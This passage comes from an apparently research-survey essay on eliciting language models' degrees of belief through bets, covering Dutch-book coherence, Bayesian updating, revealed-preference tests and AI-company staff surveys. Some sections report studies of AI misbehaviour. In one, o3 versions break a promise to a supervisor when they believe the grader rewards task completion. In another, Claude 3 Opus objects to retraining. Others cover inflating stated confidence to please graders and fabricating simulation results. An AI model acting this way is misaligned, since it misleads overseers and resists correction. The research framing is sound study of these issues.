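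Variation in a model's belief between conversations could explain many of the mismatches between reports and bets that Pal and colleagues found when forecast and price were close, but few of those in which a model bet against a confident forecast. Suppose a model's belief about an event follows a bell curve across conversations, with an average of 55% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and the market price is 50 cents. Even if the model always bets according to its belief in that conversation, a report from one conversation and a bet from another will fall on opposite sides of the price 43% of the time. If the average is 70%, this happens only about 4% of the time.

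Ramsey measured the beliefs of one person at one time, and the nearest equivalent for a language model is one conversation at one point. Researchers can copy a conversation at that point, ask for a report in one copy and offer a bet in the other. Neither copy contains the other's answer, and both start from the same reasoning.

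## Whether stated probabilities are coherent

A model's stated probability for a claim may match its bet on that claim even when its probabilities for related claims are inconsistent with one another. If a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its denial, either it has no single degree of belief in the claim or at least one of the numbers does not match it.

### A sure loss on three tickets

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 that an AI company will release its next model in spring, 0.3 that it will do so in summer, and 0.6 that it will do so in spring or summer. The last figure should be 0.8. The forecaster will buy or sell a $1 ticket on any of these claims at the stated probability. A bettor sells the forecaster a spring ticket for 50 cents and a summer ticket for 30 cents, and buys a "spring or summer" ticket from the forecaster for 60 cents. The table shows the forecaster's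 gains and losses in cents.

| Release | Spring ticket | Summer ticket | "Spring or summer" ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | +50 | −30 | −40 | −20 |
| Summer | −50 | +70 | −40 | −20 |
| Neither | −50 | −30 | +60 | −20 |

De Finetti proved that, for any finite set of events, someone can make a Dutch book against the stated probabilities if and only if they don't all fit a single probability distribution. One half of the proof is easy. If the probabilities fit one distribution, then under that distribution every ticket has an expected gain of zero at its stated price. Any package of tickets therefore also has an expected gain of zero, so it can't lose in every case. The other half shows that if no distribution fits, some package loses in every case. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a set of answers that passes this test cannot fail any other test of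 coherence on the same answers.

The theorem does not depend on outcomes, so the test works even on questions that will take decades to settle. For the same reason, someone can pass it without being accurate or well calibrated, as the dogmatic doctor would.

### Is losing money a fault of reason?

A critic can accept the theorem but deny that it shows anything wrong with the forecaster's beliefs, because losing money is not an error of reasoning and someone who sees the three bets coming can refuse the last one. The betting argument also assumes that an agent with a probability of q will buy a ticket for up to q and sell it for q or more, which *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) calls the fair-price assumption. Someone who hates gambling will do neither, and a language model has no money to lose.

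The usual reply is that the bets only expose an inconsistency that was already there. The spring and summer tickets together pay exactly what the "spring or summer" ticket pays, but the forecaster values the pair at 80 cents and the single ticket at 60. The forecaster values the same payoff in two different ways, whether or not anyone offers a bet. Ramsey similarly objected that an incoherent person's choices would depend on the wording of the options.

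This reply still assumes that two tickets together are worth the sum of their separate prices, which a determined critic could reject. De Finetti's other argument, which doesn't involve prices, is that incoherence makes the Brier penalty larger than it needs to be, whatever happens. If the forecaster replaces 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 with the nearest coherent set, which is about 0.433, 0.233 and 0.667, the total penalty falls by 0.013 whether the release comes in spring, in summer or in neither. This is probably the better argument for language models, because it doesn't assume that they have desires.

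### Measuring incoherence

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. Write p_i for the stated probability of event i, and b_i for the number of $1 tickets the bettor buys on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. Let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor's profit in outcome j is

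Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i), summed over the events

The bettor chooses the stakes to make the smallest of these profits as large as possible, subject to Σ |b_i| ≤ 1. Without that limit, doubling every stake would double the profit. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. In the release example, the best plan is to stake a third of a unit on each ticket, which guarantees a profit of 0.20/3, or about 0.067.

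The same number also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. To make the whole set coherent, at least one probability must move by at least this much, and none needs to move by more. Lowering 0.5 and 0.3 by 0.067 each and raising 0.6 by 0.067 is enough.

Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the measure with an especially incoherent set of answers about a stock's return on the next day. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of the narrow ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one makes 0.0334/3, or about 0.011, whatever the stock does.

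Andrews and Sarkar put such questions to 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for 100 stock-days (a particular stock on a particular date) in late 2025. Each model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, which can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They normally asked each question in a separate conversation. Including variations on this design, they collected 365,100 answers, most of them from the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

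The guaranteed profit averaged 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. This means that GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities were typically within about 0.2 percentage points of a coherent set, while Mistral Small 3.2's were about 20 points away. The average Brier penalties varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

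The Brier penalties probably fall in a narrow range largely because hardly anyone can predict tomorrow's stock returns. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who always stated the frequencies given by that curve would have an average penalty of about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. Coherence can distinguish between models even when the outcome is hard to predict.

### Fourteen questions at once, and a phone battery

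When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, its answers were almost coherent, and the remaining incoherence was about as large as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also made the answers more coherent. Asking about two events without such a close connection made them less coherent than asking about each event alone.

Filbry and colleagues found a similar pattern in forecasts of political, economic and social events. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, they could make a Dutch book in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the related questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These rates include every Dutch book, however small its profit.

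Irrelevant remarks can make a model less coherent. In another variation, Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast. A note saying "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" significantly increased GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, as did one about having had coffee. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came from notes in which the requester reported a gut feeling of 70% or said they felt optimistic. Useful information had mixed effects. Incoherence fell when the prompt stated how many past returns fell in each range, but rose when the prompt instructed the model to count them itself and start from those proportions.

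Researchers had found incoherence in earlier models by testing them against selected rules of probability. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used identities that any coherent probabilities must satisfy, and found that models broke them systematically, with errors that resembled people's. When Zhu and Griffiths asked a model about the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most for middling probabilities, as people's do. Andrews reports that Paleka and colleagues (2025) checked forecasts linked by negation, conjunction and conditional probability. They found substantial violations even in models that reasoned at length, and found that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

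Newer models almost always follow some of the rules. The probability that two events both happen cannot be higher than the probability of either one, and *OptimismBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke this rule in its English questions. But in about 30% of comparisons, their probabilities moved the wrong way as a dose increased. People did worse than GPT-5 in a comparison cited by Jhang (2026) in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, with a violation rate of 58.5% against 18.8%.

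### Changing one's mind

A set of probabilities can be coherent today and coherent tomorrow but change in the wrong way overnight. Under Bayes's rule, the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E should be

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose the safety researcher gives a probability of 0.2 that the next model is over the danger threshold. The researcher thinks a certain warning sign has a probability of 0.9 of appearing if the model is over the threshold and 0.1 if it isn't. After seeing the sign, the researcher's degree of belief that the model is over the threshold should be 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

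We can compare a model's new probability with the one its own earlier numbers imply. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) made this comparison for two models and found their reported probabilities consistently too low, though the errors were smaller than people's.

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of having models take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, and others followed a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the tasks. The paper concluded that the models' beliefs about the world were wrong to begin with. Bayes's rule carries such errors through to the result. If the warning sign in fact appears in half of all safe models, the right answer is 0.31 rather than 0.69, and someone who only raised 0.2 to 0.3 would be closer to it. But models' own ways of updating are not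 reliably better. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) found that models' probabilities were often more accurate before the models received extra information than after.

Models update probabilities much more accurately when they reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues invented protein families and gave models every probability needed to identify a sample from test results. Five open models got the updates wrong when they answered without reasoning, but the three of them that could also reason came close to the exact answers when they did. In a harder version that required a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly by reasoning alone but did well once it could run code. Models that could only reason sometimes made up simulation results.

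These protein tasks mostly test calculation, since the prompt supplied the numbers. Filbry and colleagues used a game of 20 Questions to compare each model's updates with that model's own judgements of how well each animal fitted each answer. When Gemma 4 31B reasoned, its updates remained mostly consistent with its judgements for up to ten answers.

### A misread belief or no single belief

Incoherent reports could come from a model with one coherent set of beliefs that we measure badly, or from a model that has no such set. Random variation in the answers explains little of the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way all five times, so averaging its answers helped only a little. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. The sum of its two probabilities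 differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times as much as its variation between repeats would produce.

Systematic measurement error is harder to rule out. Suppose a model believes to degree 0.3 that a stock will rise, and the remark about the phone battery pulls each of its reports a tenth of the way towards 70%. It will report 0.34 for a rise and 0.70 for no rise, which sum to 1.04. The reports are then incoherent even though the model's beliefs are coherent. Jev's errors look partly like this. When exactly one of three labels applied to a text, its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average.

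Li and colleagues also compared two ways of getting probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B. Its token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, while its written probabilities for the two tended to add up to slightly more than 1. Since the model was the same, at least some of the incoherence must come from how the probabilities were obtained.

Matta and colleagues argue that when measured beliefs violate the laws of probability, the beliefs are incoherent, the measurement is inaccurate, or both. They suggest checking whether a measure gives the same result when the question is reworded. If it does but the violations remain, the beliefs are incoherent. In their main experiment, the spread of repeated answers implied more confidence in a two-step question than in its second step alone 31% of the time, although the second step was easier. But this measure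 also shifted by an average of 0.16 when they reworded a question, so by their standard we can't yet conclude that the beliefs are incoherent.

The model's written confidences broke the same rule only 4.9% of the time, but this was because it was almost certain of everything. When it gave several different answers to the same question, its stated confidences in them added up to far more than 1.

Models do much better when related questions appear together, which is the best evidence that no single belief lies behind their answers. Filbry and colleagues infer that models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation shared between conversations. A model that can see all 14 questions can adjust its answers until they add up, so the improvement doesn't show that it held a coherent belief all along. GPT-OSS-120B gives almost exactly the same answer each time it is asked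 a question, so differences between conversations can't explain its incoherence. It seems to work out a stable answer to each question, but from a starting point that can differ between questions.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a reason to expect incoherent probabilities from systems trained to predict text. Suppose half of the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, but 80% of those who write formally assert it and only 20% of those who write informally do. A perfect predictor will give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one, so it has no single probability for the claim itself. A bettor can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the claim is true for 20 cents and sell it for 80. A larger model would not remove the gap, because the prediction is already perfect. Later training may reduce the effect,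 but when Dragonevskiy put statements to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in both Russian and English, 13% of them still allowed a guaranteed profit of more than 25 cents per dollar staked.

How much this matters depends on the size of the incoherence. If the error is 0.2 points, like GPT-OSS-120B's on the basic questions, we can still treat a model's answers as one set of beliefs with a small margin of error, but we can't if the error is 20 points. Even then, the model could have beliefs that contradict one another. Elliott's version of Ramsey's theory allows this, and Yamin and colleagues note that an agent can truthfully report beliefs that are not fully consistent.

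### Training a model to be coherent

Andrews proposes using the size of the best Dutch book against a model as a penalty in training. This requires no answer key, so a developer could generate as many questions as it liked. Andrews warns that reducing the penalty must not be the only goal of training, because foolish probabilities can be coherent.

Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on factual questions with a penalty for exploitable probabilities. On statements paired with their denials, the median profit a bettor could guarantee against the model fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, the model became coherent at the expense of accuracy. Some of its probabilities settled at 0.5, and others were extreme and consistent but had little to do with the facts. Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known. Over ten new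 runs, the guaranteed profit averaged 0.0015, and the model answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% after ordinary training. Larger models still had trouble, and one of four runs with the 7-billion-parameter version collapsed on factual questions.

Better scores after such training would not show that the training had revealed the model's beliefs. In the release example, moving the forecast to the nearest coherent one improved its Brier score whatever the outcome, and anyone could do that on paper without knowing what the forecaster believed. Dragonevskiy tried a similar correction on the untrained model's answers, and accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on statements paired with their denials but fell from 50% to 47% on statements paired with rewordings.

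Looking inside a model can provide better evidence. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend flights after seeing which ones a user has chosen. One was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another on the user's true choices. The researchers inserted a different belief about the user's tastes into each model's internal activity and checked whether its recommendations changed when and only when they should. The first model scored 0.77 and the second 0.52, which is close to chance. Training can therefore give a model a belief that it at least partly uses. But the first model learned from examples of good recommendations, and a penalty on stated probabilities might not have the same effect.

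Researchers could compare a model's stated probabilities with its choices before and after coherence training. Suppose an untrained model gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its denial, while its choices at various odds imply a degree of belief of 0.7 in the claim. The researchers then train it for coherence on other subjects, using only its stated probabilities, and repeat the original questions and choices.

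| Reports after training | Choices after training imply | What the training did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 | Brought the reports into line with the belief |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.7 | Only tidied the reports |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | Changed the belief as well as the reports |

The test would need hundreds of claims, because a stated probability that has been tidied up can match a choice by chance. It would also need a model whose choices depend enough on the prizes to reveal a belief.

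## Whether a model has preferences that a bet can use

Maya's indifference between the two coin-toss arrangements showed what she believed about the coin only because she would rather sail than iron. If she did not care how she spent Saturday, she would be indifferent between them whatever she believed about the coin. Similarly, a language model's bets show nothing about its beliefs if it has no preference among the prizes. Its preferences also have to stay the same from one question to the next, because Ramsey's method combines many choices.

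### What a model could win

Most experiments name a prize in the prompt, such as points or play money, but nothing happens to the model if it wins. To see whether such prizes matter, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small Sudokus. Some prompts promised money for each correct answer, but this had no detectable effect on accuracy.

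This is only weak evidence that models have no preference for money. On four of the tasks, the models already averaged 90% or more without any promise. Pay gets people to make an effort they would rather avoid, but a model that always does its best has no more effort to give. Choosing between two bets requires no extra effort, so payoffs might guide that choice even if they cannot improve how well a model solves Sudoku. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the strongest model chose roughly as the stated payoffs required.

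During training, a program uses reward to adjust the model's parameters, but the model doesn't receive the reward as a person receives wages. Training may produce a model that pursues reward, or one that merely has habits that were rewarded. In an ordinary conversation, an experimenter has no such reward to offer.

### Promises of real money

Researchers can, however, give money to a charity that a model chooses. In one early trial, they put Claude 3 Opus in a fictional situation in which Anthropic was training it towards goals it disliked, and gave it the option to object. It objected in 85% of cases in one version and 75% in another. When the researchers also promised to send its objection to Anthropic's head of model welfare, these rates rose to 94% and 92%. Adding a promise of money made almost no difference, but the rates had little room left to rise, so the trial does not show that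 the model was indifferent to money.

The researchers kept their promise and gave away $4,000. Marginal Revolution's *The Strange, Strange World of Alignment Training* (2025) quotes their account of the donations. Half of the money went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI because most of the model's requests concerned giving AI systems good values. In one conversation, though, the model replied that it had no interests or needs that required a budget.

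Finlinson and West (2025), in *Making deals with AIs*, offered several models a share of $100 for evidence that they were misaligned, meaning that their goals or behaviour differed from what their developers intended. Only two Gemini models claimed a share. One asked for tests of its biases, which Finlinson and West carried out, and the other asked for donations to alignment research. In earlier test runs, Finlinson and West had told the models that the reward was not real, but told them to behave as if it were. The models seemed to behave much the same with and without the real reward. This suggests that the real money added little, although a model following that instruction would also behave the same.

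A more casual example comes from an Anthropic experiment in which models traded goods on people's behalf. Futurism's *Art of the Deal* describes a model whose user let it buy itself a gift for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. To use ping-pong balls as a prize in a bet, we would need to know that the model would choose them again tomorrow, and which other things it would choose them over.

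The model also has to believe that the researcher will pay a real prize. Suppose it believes a claim to degree 0.8 but sees only a 50% chance that the researcher will pay. A bet that promises $100 if the claim is true is then worth as much to the model as $40 already in a charity's account (0.8 × 0.5 × $100). An observer who ignored the doubt about payment would put the belief at 0.4. The researcher can avoid this error by comparing the bet with a lottery for the same prize, promised by the same researcher. The doubt then halves the value of both, and the model is indifferent between them when the lottery's chance of winning is 0.8.

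Others have proposed ways to make the promises more credible. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, suggests that trusted people sign a contract with the AI company on the model's behalf, since courts already enforce people's contracts. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes a string of text that companies would show a model only when everything they tell it is true.

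Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the question of whether such a deal is with a single conversation or with the underlying model. Donations partly avoid this problem, because a charity can still benefit after the conversation ends. The article reports that some researchers think it doesn't matter whether a model wants payment, as long as payment changes its behaviour. That may be enough for a deal, but to measure belief, we also need the behaviour to change in proportion to the odds and the prizes.

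### How steady the preferences are

Suppose a model prefers that we give $10 to a food bank rather than a library, to the library rather than an animal shelter, and to the shelter rather than the food bank. If the $10 is going to the library, the model should be willing to give up a cent to send it to the food bank instead, another cent to send it to the shelter, and a third to send it back to the library. The model has then lost three cents, and the $10 is going where it was at the start. No set of utilities fits this cycle of preferences, because giving to the food bank would need a higher utility than itself.

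Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choice among three options are cycles.

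Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, as Ramsey assumed people do. This held even when the model had to judge the probabilities itself, as with the result of a future election. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same across seven languages and several wordings. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

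Mazeika and colleagues found that when a model had no clear preference, it often chose the same letter whichever order the options were in. GPT-4o tended to choose A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose B. They interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. As evidence, they show that averaging over both orders makes the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. This is not conclusive, because averaging would also help if favouring one letter were simply an error. A researcher could instead let the model say it is indifferent, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) does by adding the options "Equal Preference" and "Depends / Cannot Decide".

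Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also found evidence for both sides. They had 12 models choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. Every model reliably preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and cycles were rare. The table shows how five of the models scored on three tests, where 1 is a perfect score.

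| Model | No cycles | Treats identical portfolios alike | Unaffected by a clearly worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |

When two portfolios were identical, most models chose almost entirely by position. Buchanan and Foster see no economic harm in this, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the original two also changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two over the other. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not, and that this instability shows mainly when the model is close to indifferent. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra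 for a View?* (2026) likewise found that the order of options affected every model it tested, though it affected the larger ones less.

This is a serious weakness for Ramsey's method, which works by finding the point at which someone is indifferent. Suppose a model believes a claim to degree 0.7 and must choose between a prize if the claim is true and a lottery that gives the same prize with a known chance r. If the model slightly favours whichever option comes first, it may be indifferent at r = 0.8 when the claim comes first and at r = 0.6 when the lottery comes first. Averaging the two recovers 0.7 if the bias is equally strong in both orders. Buchanan and Foster make a correction of this kind before testing for cycles. The effect of an irrelevant third option is harder to correct, so an experimenter should offer only two options at a time.

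### Testing purchases for consistency

Economists have similar tests for purchases, where the buyer chooses amounts. Suppose a model shops for a household with $10 a day. On Monday, apples cost $1 each and loaves $2, and it buys two apples and four loaves. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys four apples and two loaves. Tuesday's basket would have cost $8 on Monday, so on Monday the model seems to prefer the basket it bought to Tuesday's basket with $2 left over. But Monday's basket would also have cost $8 on Tuesday, so on Tuesday the model seems to have the opposite preference.

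The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such cycles, including longer ones. Afriat's theorem states that some sensible utility function can explain a set of purchases if and only if they satisfy GARP. Andrews pairs this with de Finetti's theorem about Dutch books, since neither test requires knowing the correct answers. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is one measure of how badly purchases violate GARP. It is the largest share of each budget we can count without finding a contradiction. In the example it is 0.8, because each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget.

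Andrews proposes such measures as tests and training penalties, and relies on earlier experiments for evidence. In a 2023 experiment, Yiting Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's index averaged more than 0.997 in each of four areas, higher than people's in comparable experiments. But each choice involved only two goods and there were few budgets, so contradictions were less likely to appear. Other researchers found that assigning a model a specialist role, such as biotechnology expert, made it considerably less consistent. Andrews therefore suggests testing for consistency within one fixed role.

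Andrews describes another test that comes closer to Ramsey's aim, because it tests for a belief and a utility function together. Suppose a model can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains on Saturday and others that pay $1 if it stays dry.

| Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Budget | Tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | 40 cents | $10 | 12 rain, 7 dry |
| 50 cents | 50 cents | $9 | 7 rain, 11 dry |

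These purchases satisfy GARP, because the first set of tickets would have cost $9.50 at the second prices, which is over the budget. But no single belief explains both purchases if the buyer dislikes risk and values a dollar equally in either weather. Such a buyer would hold more rain tickets than dry ones at the first prices only if their degree of belief in rain was at least 0.6, and more dry tickets than rain ones at the second prices only if it was at most 0.5. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved in 2015 exactly which purchases a single belief and a single risk-averse utility function can explain.

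People often fail these tests. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) used data on 154 people who each made 50 choices among three goods, and only 20 of them satisfied GARP. They trained Chronos-2, a model that forecasts series of numbers, on invented shoppers who all satisfied GARP, then had it predict the real people's choices. This training reduced its error by 31% for the next choice and by 17% to 18% over longer periods. They did not test a language model's preferences.

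Assuming consistent preferences can be useful even when the assumption is not strictly true. It seems reasonable to allow language models the same latitude as people, as long as the experimenter also measures how inconsistent they are. Aguiar and Kashaev warn that the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), a measure of consistency, is sensitive to the design of an experiment, so scores from different sets of budgets may not be comparable.

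### A bet on the model's own answer

In many of the experiments in earlier sections, a model bets on its own answer. A proposition is ethically neutral for a model if the model is indifferent to whether it is true, considered in itself. "My answer is correct" may not be ethically neutral, because developers train models to give correct answers, and a model that has any preferences probably prefers to be right.

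Wanting to be right does not necessarily distort the measurement. Suppose a model believes its answer to degree 0.6, values being right at 50, and values a prize at 10. We offer it a choice between getting the prize if its answer is right and getting the same prize with chance r. The first option is worth 0.6 × (50 + 10) = 36, and the second is worth 0.6 × 50 + 10r. Being right contributes 30 to both, so the options are equal when r is 0.6, the model's degree of belief.

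The distortion appears when the prize itself is worth more to the model if it was right. Suppose the prize is worth 20 after a right answer and 10 after a wrong one, perhaps because the model treats points as a mark of success. The value of being right cancels as before, so it can be left out. The bet is then worth 0.6 × 20 = 12, and the lottery is worth r × (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10) = 16r. The model is now indifferent at r = 0.75, so an observer would overestimate its belief, which is 0.6. An experimenter could apply Ramsey's remedy and value the prize separately after right and wrong answers, or could ask about claims that don't involve the model.

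Some evidence suggests that models treat an answer differently when it is presented as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions with four options and asked how likely each option was to be correct. They presented each option in turn, either as the model's own earlier answer or as the user's. Since exactly one option is correct, the four probabilities should add up to 100%. The average total was between about 135% and 243% when the options appeared as the user's, depending on how the researchers measured confidence, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in answers presented as its own.

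This may mean that models want their own answers to be right, so that these propositions are not neutral for them. That link to Ramsey is an inference, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that it was confident in it. A person might trust a note in their own handwriting for the same reason, without wanting it to be true. The researchers recorded only confidence, so the experiment cannot decide between these explanations.

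Bets could help to show whether a model is really surer of an answer when the answer appears to be its own, or only states a higher percentage. If it is surer than when the answer appears to be the user's, a lottery should need a higher chance of winning before the model prefers it to a bet on the answer. If only the stated percentage changes, the model has probably learned to speak more confidently about its own work. Meanwhile, presenting a model's answer as the user's is easy, and it lowered the calibration error of all six open models on this set of questions.

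### When the model expects a grade

Training may also have given some models a preference for whatever they believe earns reward. This preference is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model seeking a high grade behaves the same way as one seeking to do what its developer intends. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

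Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming job. A supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain tool, but the model can't finish the job without it.

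The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents changed its behavior mainly when they described the grader as rewarding honesty.

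To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a known party, either the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The test usually identified that party, but it did less well with the models trained to please users. They also used harmless choices of programming style. In the o3 versions, the grader's supposed taste gained influence during training, while the outcomes of conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

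Højmark and colleagues did not study confidence, so any conclusion about it is an inference. A model that wants a good grade has a reason to be honest if it expects a proper scoring rule, but it may expect a grader that likes confident answers. Suppose it expects the reward that Damani and colleagues used, plus a bonus of 0.2 times the confidence q that it states. If its degree of belief is p, its expected reward is

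p² − (q − p)² + 0.2q

which is highest when q = p + 0.1. A model that is 70% sure will therefore write "80%". The written figure depends on the model's guess about the grader as well as on its belief about the answer, and the experimenter may not know what that guess is.

Researchers could adapt the same method to test for this. They would teach one copy of a model that graders reward high confidence while users want accurate percentages, and teach another copy the reverse. If the first copy then stated higher confidence than the second on the same questions, while both made the same choices between bets and lotteries, the expected grade would have changed the reports but not the beliefs. The bets would have to look ungraded, since a model that expects a grade for its bets might adjust them to suit the graders too.

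### A preference that lasts for one task

A defender of Ramsey's method can reply that it doesn't require a model to have lifelong desires. People playing Monopoly want Monopoly money for an evening, and an observer can learn from their trades how likely they think someone is to land on a certain square. Likewise, if a model tries to win points throughout a task, its bets may reveal what it believes during that task. Andrews's advice to test within one role fits this reply.

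Developers may even be able to train the needed preference into a model. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards each of two chosen attitudes to risk, one of them close to neutral, and its choices closely matched both targets. A risk-neutral model has no reason to adjust its reported probabilities to reduce risk, as a cautious person does.

To test the reply, researchers would first check that points guide the model's choices. They could offer a bet on a coin that the prompt describes as landing heads 70% of the time, then reverse the prizes so that the model gains on tails. If points guide its choices, the model should change sides. The researchers would then measure its degree of belief in some other claim with several sets of prizes, in both orders, within copies of the same conversation. If a prize of 10 points, a prize of 1,000 points and a real donation all give about the same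 figure, such as 0.7, the model's preferences are steady enough for this purpose.

Even if a model's bets match its stated probability, they may add no independent evidence. The model may write "I am 70% sure" in its reasoning and then use that figure to work out which bet wins the most points on average. Researchers should therefore also collect choices from models that answer without writing out their reasoning, and check whether those choices imply the same figure.

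## What staff incentives do to staff probabilities

Staff at an AI company clearly have preferences, but their beliefs are hard to measure because they care about the events whose probability their employer wants to know. The proposition "the model will cross the danger threshold" is not ethically neutral, in Ramsey's sense, for a safety researcher whose shares, job and friendships depend on the next model.

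### Where a company asks its staff

Anthropic's judgement of Claude Opus 4.6, described in section 1, rested mainly on a staff survey. The danger threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also had automated research tasks to test for this ability, but according to the system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks, the model did so well on most of them that they were no longer useful.

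Anthropic had included a staff survey as early as the system card for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The table compares three later surveys.

| Model | Staff surveyed | Question | First answers | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool | Can it completely automate a junior researcher? | None thought it crossed the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | None reported |
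| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16, from a wider range of roles | Is there more than a 50% chance that three months of improvements to its tools could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher? | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible | Anthropic contacted the last five, then reported 0 of 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | Much the same | 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months, 1 thought it already possible | None |

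For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had the participants test the model on their own work for more than two hours. It set a rule that it would conclude the model had not reached the threshold if fewer than half of them thought it could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. Eight of the 18 could therefore have answered yes without changing the decision. Anthropic set no such rule for Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, it relied mainly on daily experience with the model and called the result a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who applies the safety rules. For the later Mythos 5, it relied on its own use of the model and a trend in benchmark scores.

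OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not seem to have published a staff survey of this kind with a count of the answers. Most of the criticism below is of Anthropic because it published enough for others to criticise.

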